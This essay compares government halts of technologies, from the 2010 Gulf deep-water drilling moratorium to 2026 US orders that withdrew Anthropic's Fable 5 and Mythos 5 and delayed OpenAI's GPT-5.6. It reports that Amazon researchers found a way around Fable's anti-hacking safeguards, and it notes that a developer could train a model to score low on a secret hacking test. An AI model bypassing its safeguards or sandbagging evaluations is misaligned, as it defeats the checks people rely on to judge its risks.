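The Interior Department leases the seabed to oil companies and issues their drilling permits. On 28 May Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, suspended the drilling of new deep-water wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 rigs but left existing wells in production. The Gulf produced 31 per cent of American oil, so keeping those wells running greatly reduced the order's immediate effect on energy supplies.

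Hornbeck Offshore Services, which owned supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other shipping and shipyard companies joined it. None of them drilled for oil, but they were losing contracts. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction.

### Why the judge blocked the moratorium

The department clearly had the power to suspend drilling, whereas the legal basis of the US government orders that held back AI models in 2026 was in doubt. Congress had authorised suspensions when there was a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm. But a court can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency does not explain how the facts led to it. Feldman found that the companies would probably win on this ground, and he set out the gaps in the department's explanation in *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the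 Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010).

A department report stated that seven engineers had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but the draft they reviewed proposed a pause only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. Officials added the blanket moratorium afterwards. Eight of the experts the department had consulted, including five of the seven reviewers, said publicly that they disagreed with it.

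The order applied to wells in more than 500 feet of water, a depth that the report never mentioned. The department had not shown that the other 33 rigs were dangerous, and most had passed an inspection since the explosion. It also had not considered suspending each rig only until it met new safety standards.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest of Earthjustice, in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, thought the comparison supported the government, because it would be reasonable to ground a fleet of 747s after one crashed until investigators knew why. The comparison depends on whether the rigs shared a fault. Aircraft of the same model have the same parts, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after seeing similarities between two crashes. The rigs belonged to many companies, and in May the government had not shown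 that they shared a weakness.

There was some evidence that other rigs were also unsafe. In one study, the blades meant to cut the drill pipe and close the well failed on three of the six rigs tested. Judge Feldman could not see how this justified a limit of 500 feet. His objection was a good reason to redraw the limit, but not to assume that the other rigs were safe. He was right that the limit was poorly explained, but he gave too little weight to the damage a second blowout could do.

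### The second order

The injunction did not restart drilling. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend it, partly because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume. Four days later Salazar replaced the moratorium with a new order.

| | Order of 28 May | Order of 12 July |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | New wells in more than 500 feet of water | Wells drilled with a blowout preventer on the seabed, or with one on a floating rig |
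| Rigs directly affected | 33 | 33 |
| Explanation | A one-page memorandum, following a 30-day safety review | About 30 pages, with three separate reasons |
| Planned end | After six months | 30 November, or sooner if the threats had been dealt with |

The two orders stopped the same number of rigs and were due to end around the same time. Jenner & Block's *U.S. Issues New Deepwater Drilling Suspension* (2010) confirms the number for the second order. Salazar had changed his explanation for the restriction much more than the restriction itself. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* judged that he had directly addressed the court's main concern.

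In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), Salazar argued that investigators needed time to find out what had gone wrong, that the industry did not know how to stop a deep-water blowout, and that the spill response was using equipment that would be needed for a second spill. Only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, and tests of the ones intended for BP's relief wells had revealed unexpected problems. He conceded that deep-water drilling had a good safety record, but noted that it had begun in earnest only in the late 1990s.

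Much of this evidence did not exist in May. Governments often have to act in an emergency before they know its cause, and the BP blowout preventer was still on the seabed in July. But even without knowing the cause, officials could have accurately described what their experts had endorsed and explained why they had chosen 500 feet. They could also have begun with a shorter halt while they gathered evidence for a longer one.

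The department lifted the second order before any court had ruled on its merits. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the moratorium after he had blocked it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order. A government that loses in court because it explained its order poorly can therefore issue a new one with a better explanation, if it already has the legal power to do so.

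### The jobs forecast and the jobs lost

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called the moratorium "a second economic disaster", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. The Interior Department itself had expected it to eliminate about 23,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010), an industry account, reports that Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated the loss in the Gulf region at 19,536 jobs.

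In September a group of federal agencies estimated that the moratorium might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. According to Knowledge Problem's *Estimating Job Losses Due to the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, the agencies' standard method gave a loss of nearly 20,000, and they reached the lower range by assuming that the true effect would be only 40 to 60 per cent of that.

The agencies also found no net loss of jobs in the region, partly because BP was spending heavily and hiring clean-up crews, according to WBUR's *Feds* (2010). In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy found that employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes were higher than they would otherwise have been, especially in the parishes that depended most on oil. Employment fell in Gulf Coast counties in Florida, where there was little drilling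 to stop.

Louisiana therefore did not suffer the severe overall loss of jobs that had been predicted. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the drilling ban, so the results do not show that the moratorium itself was harmless. A halt without billions of dollars in emergency spending might have done more economic harm. Some people lost work while others found it, and BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers.

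### Safety rules and the return to drilling

Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. BP had sealed the well in September, which freed ships and equipment for any new spill. The department had also announced two sets of rules. The first imposed standards for well design, drilling fluids and the testing of blowout preventers. The second required companies to set up a system for managing safety and environmental hazards within a year.

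The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* set the terms for restarting. Before drilling, a company's chief executive had to certify that it complied with the regulations, and the company had to show that it could promptly get equipment to contain a blowout. Major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a new containment system, but it was not yet ready, so the department approved the first deep-water well of the kind it had suspended only on 28 February 2011, nine months after the original order. The need for a permit had kept companies from drilling for longer than the moratorium had.

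Some reforms took much longer. Salazar had said in October 2010 that he expected further rules, including one on backup blades for cutting the drill pipe. The department did not adopt that requirement until 2016. The first Trump administration relaxed other parts of the 2016 rules in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023.

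## US government orders that held back AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, less than five hours after the company received a letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of a rival model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The Commerce Department's authority over AI models was doubtful, but it got what it wanted because both companies complied. The Interior Department, by contrast, lost in court over its 2010 oil drilling order because it explained the order badly, even though its authority over drilling was clear.

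### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the flaws were in code that experts had studied for decades. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. The company gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more software firms, so they could fix their systems before attackers found the same flaws.

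The model led the White House to reconsider its promise of light regulation. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to review new models, and some officials wanted the government to see each model first without being able to block it. The Commerce Department also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

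President Trump rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

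Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework that agencies had until 1 August to design, developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before the public gets it.

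Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section should be read "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause was narrower than it appeared, because it stopped agencies from citing the order as a source of licensing power but let them use any power that Congress had given them in another law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department claimed to have such a power.

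### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. The review framework was still more than seven weeks away. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

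On 12 June officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. He argued that the flaw was narrow. The officials disagreed, and one later called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

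Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Because export rules treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", the requirement also covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

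The letter restricted only foreigners, so in principle Americans could go on using both models. But Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut the models off for everyone. Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

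### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear predated Fable. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China, and Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan.

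*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the administration also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the export controls, and that the company bans the use of its products from within China. Sacks gave a different reason for the order, saying that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei dismissed the flaw as minor and refused to fix it.

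Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No tester had discovered a method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general. Anthropic doubted that any developer could yet make perfect safeguards, and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

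More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

Anthropic was probably right about this flaw, since outside specialists agreed with it. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but nobody else can judge them because the results are unpublished. The government had a better argument about the model as a whole. Anthropic had warned for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, so Fable's safety depended on its safeguards. An official who believed that warning had reason to act on a small flaw before someone found a larger one. The argument that weaker models could do the same thing addresses the concern about the demonstration, but not about what Fable might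 do if its safeguards failed completely.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the government had cleared the release. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier made the weaker claim that Anthropic announced its plans several times and the government did not object. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if officials did not object. No law gave silence or approval any legal effect for AI models, so Anthropic could not rely on either when officials changed their minds.

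Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic went to court. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the export controls. The restriction on GPT-5.6 somewhat supports his denial, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But without a published standard, Anthropic could not check whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

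### Is a remote service an export?

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

Sending a copy of a model's files to another country looks like an ordinary export, but customers abroad use Fable without receiving the model. They send text to a server and get text back. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free speech question, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

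The letter also cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign adversary's military intelligence could use. Those laws match the government's stated fear more closely, but fear of Chinese or Russian spies poorly explains shutting out every Canadian customer and every foreign engineer at Anthropic.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. A lawsuit might have taken longer to bring Fable back. The shipping companies that challenged the drilling moratorium in 2010 won their injunction 25 days after the order, which was fast for a court. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight with the government would have worried investors. The legal question is still open, so another developer that received such a letter would have to decide whether to obey without knowing if it was valid.

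### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington by 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider currently impossible. Politico then reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future flaws are.

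The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, told Anthropic that its first changes were inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The company made more changes, and the heads of the agencies involved gradually gave their approval. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed off the market for several more days. It was meant for the general public, so the government could not check its users as it could the short list of organisations using Mythos.

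On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models and to report malicious activity to the government. It had also agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, which gave the government a say in later launches.

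As reported, the letter of 12 June contained none of these terms. It included instructions for applying for a licence but not the criteria for getting one. After Three Mile Island, the owners of similar reactors knew which equipment and training they had to improve, and most of the work took weeks. Anthropic had to find out the requirements by proposing changes and seeing whether the agencies accepted them.

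The harm from the halt is hard to estimate. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs. People who wanted to use the models to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access. Axios warned that, in the longer term, foreign customers might decide not to depend on American AI if Washington could cut them off overnight.

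It's unclear whether the halt made anyone safer. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. If other models already had the same weakness, as Anthropic's supporters said, attackers could have used those instead while Fable was offline.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. Instead it released a preview to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company said it was doing so at the government's request, in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model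 for a broad launch.

No law or order compelled OpenAI to wait, but it would have launched the model sooner without the request. In 2014 the government had likewise asked privately funded laboratories to pause their gain-of-function research, with no penalty if they refused. OpenAI also faced no stated penalty, but the government had just taken its main rival's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the Anthropic order an implicit threat to every other developer.

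Fear may not have been OpenAI's only motive. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", and that he disliked the idea of "the government picking the customers". Drug approval differs in this respect, because the FDA can restrict who may prescribe a risky drug but does not choose which hospitals get a new medicine first. A government that picks the early users of an AI model gives those companies an advantage over their competitors, even if it chooses them only for security reasons.

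### A framework outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to invited companies, and participants could not scan or photograph it. The executive order classified the hacking test but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

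People briefed on the meetings described the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, review the models. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

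The review's timing makes it less useful for hazards that arise during development, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, but Axios does not specify whether these are the company's employees or the government's. If they are the company's, the review would briefly restrict internal use as well as sale.

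Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less effective. According to Semafor, companies that were not at the meeting may decline to take part because they know too little about the scheme. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the arrangement favours the large developers that have seen the rules. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. The hacking test may need to stay secret, because details could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to score low. But publishing how long a review lasts, which officials are in charge and how to challenge a decision would not help an attacker.

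In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. At that point people in the industry still did not know who reviewed models or exactly which ones were covered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one. The framework also had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

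### Licensing in all but name

Critics with very different politics describe the result as a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime and says that even the administration does not seem to know what a developer must do to pass. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the system would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did.

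The White House points to the word "voluntary" and to section 3(c). It also said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", in a statement quoted by Fox 10 Phoenix's *Trump's new AI executive order*. That is true, because the framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced ones, but the critics are talking about the few models at the frontier. On 13 June an administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which amounts to preclearance for those models.

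| | FDA drug approval | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need permission? | Yes, before any sale | Yes, for any foreign access | No |
| What must it show? | That the drug is safe and effective | The letter did not specify | Unclear |
| How long can it take? | Usually 10 to 12 months for a standard review | No limit | Up to 30 days |
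| What if the company goes ahead anyway? | It commits a federal offence | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty |

In June the government imposed something very close to a licence requirement on Anthropic, and OpenAI behaved as if it faced one too. The August framework is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the scheme as voluntary and warns of gaps if major developers decline to join. A leading developer would test whether the scheme is voluntary, as the White House says, if it refused a review and released its model anyway. The critics would be right if the government responded with an export control letter and wrong if it did nothing. So far the evidence favours the critics, but it covers only three models from two companies over less than four weeks.

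A formal licence would also give companies some protection. The FDA has to tell a drug company what is wrong with its application, and a reactor owner can challenge the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in court. Under the current arrangement, a developer bears much of the burden of a licence but has no clear standards, written reasons or obvious way to appeal. Just Security suggests that the largest firms may still prefer this arrangement because they have access to the officials making the decisions, which their smaller competitors lack. The administration could not have created a mandatory scheme without a supporting law, and courts would probably have blocked any attempt.

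### How far the government's power reached

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos was the fastest halt of all these cases, taking about nine hours from the government's 1 p.m. call to the shutdown. In 1937 FDA inspectors had to track down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide in shops and homes, but Anthropic's customers used the models on servers, where the company could switch them off. The government only had to control one company. If Anthropic had published the models' parameters, people could have kept running their own copies, and the government could not have recalled those copies with a letter.

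The episode gives much less evidence about whether the government could keep a model off the market for long. Anthropic's halt lasted less than three weeks and drew no court challenge, at a time when the company was trying to repair its relations with Washington. A developer facing a six-month halt would have a stronger reason to sue, and a fair chance of winning, because the legal basis of the June letter was weak.

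The order also did little to stop development. As reported, it did not bar Anthropic from training new models or its American staff from using Fable and Mythos. Inside the company, it mainly affected foreign employees, whom the Commerce Department could restrict because of their nationality. Many of them needed the models for their work.

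## What made restraint possible

The US ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50 years, while the government's order against two AI models lasted 18 days. To compare such different cases, we ask whether each halt held. We count a halt as having held if firms or laboratories stayed stopped until the government let them resume, even if the halt was a mistake.

Most of the cases pass that test, but successes alone cannot show why halts fail. The table therefore adds two failures: the 1989 asbestos ban, most of which a court struck down, and the control of encryption software, one of the four technologies that Vermeer compares. For about two decades the US government classed encryption products as munitions and generally blocked exports of strong versions. Determined buyers abroad got strong encryption anyway, and new laws and free speech cases ended most of the controls in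 the late 1990s.

"Bearable cost" means the cost to the public, not to the company. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Case | Legal power before the trigger | Control point | Visible, traceable harm | Agency able to judge | Bearable cost | Foreign rivals | Restart terms | Firms gain from public trust | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, since 1938 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Same rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
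| Supersonic flight, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Same rule | No | No | Yes |
| Reactor licences, 1979–80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None | Written during the halt | Yes | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Over funding only | Over funding only | No | Partly | Yes | Some unrestrained | No | Little | Mostly |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Regulators acted likewise | Written during the halt | Yes | Yes |
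| Leaded petrol, 1925–26 | No | No | At refineries only | Partly | Yes | None | No | Yes | No |
| Deep-water drilling, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some unrestrained | Written during the halt | Partly | At the second attempt |
| AI models, 2026 | Doubtful | In practice | No | Partly | Yes | Unrestrained | No | Partly | Yes, briefly |
| Asbestos, 1989 | Weak | No | Yes, after decades | Yes | Disputed | Same rule | No | No | No |
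| Encryption exports, 1970s–1990s | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Unrestrained | Yes | No | No |

### Legal power and control points

A control point is the condition that comes closest to being necessary, because every halt that held against a company with something to sell had one. Aviation has several control points. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a manufacturer needs one approval for an aircraft's design and another to build copies of it. The second approval let the FAA limit Boeing's output in 2024 while airlines kept flying the aircraft they already had.

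A government can use a physical bottleneck to stop a technology only if it has the legal authority to close it. In 1925 one corporation supplied the lead additive for gasoline to the whole United States, but no federal official could order it to stop. With encryption, officials had the legal power but no bottleneck, because anyone with a copy of the software could make another. Asbestos manufacturers needed no licence to keep operating, so the EPA had to win its case before anything changed.

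Withholding public money restrains only people who cannot get money elsewhere. The US government cut most of its spending on cloud seeding after the public learned that the military had used it in the Vietnam War. According to Maastricht University (2019), preliminary research by Zahar Koretsky found that the cut had little effect on small-scale cloud seeding to relieve drought.

The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 is an exception because it held without a government order, but the field was small and publicly funded, and it had no products yet.

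Governments seem to need legal power before a crisis to impose a long compulsory halt, but not a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI obeyed officials whose authority was doubtful or absent, but for less than three weeks. The Ethyl corporation stopped sales for much longer, but voluntarily. No company in these cases obeyed a compulsory halt of many months without clear law behind it. A government that seeks the power only after a disaster may also wait a long time to get it. Congress acted quickly after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths partly because it already had a bill. Legal power is also not enough on its own. The first drilling order failed in court because officials had explained it badly.

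### What the public can do without

Every halt that lasted left most of the public with something else to use. Boeing estimated its losses at more than $18 billion, but the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months because airlines could fly older jets. After Three Mile Island, the NRC delayed new reactors but left most existing ones running. The Interior Department stopped new wells but let existing ones keep producing.

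Restraint weakened where people lacked substitutes for the restricted technology. People with AIDS had no older treatment to use instead, and their protests helped speed up drug reviews. The encryption controls lost support as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need secure connections.

A halt may not happen even when it would cause little disruption. American drivers could have managed without leaded petrol in 1926, but the federal government did not ban it. It is also hard to tell whether disruptive halts fail or governments avoid trying them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, never tried to close every reactor after Three Mile Island. The cases therefore suggest only that governments rarely attempt halts that most of the public would notice.

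### Conditions that help

Visible harm makes a halt easier to start, especially one that needs a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. But officials paused funding for gain-of-function research and stopped Anthropic's models before either was known to have caused a disaster, and the supersonic ban followed years of noise studies rather than a crash. The history of leaded petrol shows that visibility also affects which hazard gets attention.

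Opponents of nuclear power still cite old accidents. AI Impacts could not tell how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a good argument.

Regulators need less expertise to impose a halt than to end one. The FAA could set a speed limit without knowing how loud a sonic boom people would accept, but it needs to know that to set a noise limit. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on evidence that the flight paths in two crashes looked alike, then took 20 months to decide what would make the aircraft safe. The EPA's asbestos ban failed in court despite ten years of preparation. Fear of blame can also lead regulators to prolong a halt, however much they know, just as it can delay drug approvals.

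A halt is shorter and cheaper when the government specifies what must be done to end it. The owners of reactors like those at Three Mile Island had a list of repairs and training to complete, and most needed only weeks. The ban on supersonic flight had no such terms and lasted half a century. In 1973 the FAA acknowledged that the rule could change as technology advanced, according to National Law Review, but it set no noise level for a quieter aircraft to meet, so designers had no definite target until the 2026 proposal.

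Firms that depend on public trust resist regulation less and sometimes ask for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some compulsory certification, because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. But a company that needs trust may also want its product cleared quickly. The Ethyl corporation voluntarily withdrew its additive, then resumed sales once a committee of experts had found no grounds for a ban. The supersonic ban held even though manufacturers gained nothing from it.

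### What foreign rivals did

In most of these cases, fear of foreign rivals neither prevented nor shortened the halt, mainly because the rules governed what firms could sell or fly inside a country and so applied to foreign firms too. Drug approval and the supersonic ban both covered domestic and foreign firms. Domestic firms therefore avoided the loss that firm A suffers in the payoff table when a ban leaves out firm B.

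American officials launched a supersonic programme in 1963 because they feared losing the market to Europe, but Congress ended it in 1971. Fear of European competition did not prevent the FAA from banning supersonic flight over land two years later either, since Concorde had to obey the same limit. The government cited foreign competition again when it wanted to repeal the rule. In his order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump complained that regulation was "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries". No foreign airline was flying passengers at supersonic speed at the time, but American start-ups wanted to sell such aircraft, which better explains the timing.

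After 1962, many new drugs reached British patients before American ones, yet Congress kept the rule that companies must prove their drugs work. British companies had to meet the same rule to sell in the United States. The pressure that eventually sped up reviews came from American patients.

Rivalry played no visible part in the reactor pause or the return of leaded petrol. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, but it could not compete for a Pennsylvania utility's customers.

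Competition with Airbus had pushed Boeing to update the 737 quickly instead of designing a new aircraft. After the second crash, foreign governments reinforced the American halt. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, so the FAA would have been almost alone if it had let the aircraft fly. They also decided for themselves when it could return, and China waited until 2023. Airbus gained sales during the grounding, but there is little sign that this made the FAA hurry.

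Drilling rigs can move abroad when a government halts drilling. Diamond Offshore, a drilling contractor, moved two from the Gulf of Mexico to Africa during the US halt on deepwater drilling in the summer of 2010. The Interior Department still kept the halt in place until BP had sealed its well and new rules were ready.

US officials paused federal funding for gain-of-function research even though the pause could not apply to Chinese laboratories. In 2025, Trump cited research in China as one reason for restricting that funding further.

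In the AI cases of 2026, two different fears about China had opposite effects. In May Trump rejected a draft order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead. In June officials stopped Anthropic's models partly because they feared that Chinese military intelligence would use them. Foreign rivalry can therefore give a government a reason to leave its firms alone, if it fears falling behind, or to stop a product's sale, if it fears that a rival will obtain it.

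Encryption is the clearest case in which foreign competition helped end a restriction. US export controls applied to American companies but not foreign ones, and Vermeer reports some evidence that American software firms lost market share as a result. The controls also weakened security in the United States, because engineers wrote standards that allowed weak "export-grade" encryption, leaving flaws that lasted for years.

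Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, argues that governments do not always follow geopolitical incentives. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. Both cases support the argument, but they are not the hardest tests of it, because neither government gave up something it thought it could not do without. Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and Germany could get electricity from other sources.

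Some hazards are bad enough for a country to restrain itself whatever others do. Harrison's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. If the United States alone had cut them to the level set by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, it would have gained roughly $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on AI more capable than people. In its model, stopping can be in a state's own interest, depending on how large the winner's advantage is and how uncertain the states are, but it finds that room for such a moratorium is currently limited.

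If neither country gains by stopping alone, they need an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models one between the two leading AI powers. In the model, a side that holds back alone is exposed, but both benefit if they hold back together, because this lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. The agreement lasts only while each side would still have time to respond if the other secretly pressed ahead. None of the halts in the table depended on such an agreement, and they do not show whether a long halt would last if a rival kept developing a technology that both governments considered vital. The encryption case is discouraging.

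### How other researchers explain restraint

Vermeer asks how dangerous each technology is, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how hard it is for newcomers to compete, and whether it relies on physical things that a government can control. His findings on physical control agree with the table. Nuclear inspectors can track fissile material, but nobody could track every copy of an encryption program.

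He also considers consensus on norms critical. The encryption controls worked at first, after the National Security Agency began discussing its concerns openly with academics in 1979, but broke down as companies came to feel excluded. Scientists observed the recombinant DNA pause because they were a small community with a narrow safety question to answer. Editing human embryos raised wider ethical questions and involved many more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies despite his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him.

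This evidence fits voluntary restraint better than legally binding halts. Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide, Concorde's owners wanted to fly over land, and the companies that depended on drilling sued. The government did not need their agreement because it could withhold permission. Consensus seems to matter most where the government lacks that power.

AI Impacts puts even more weight on norms, especially when enforceable rules back them. Its researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, then study the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations and what people gave up in each:

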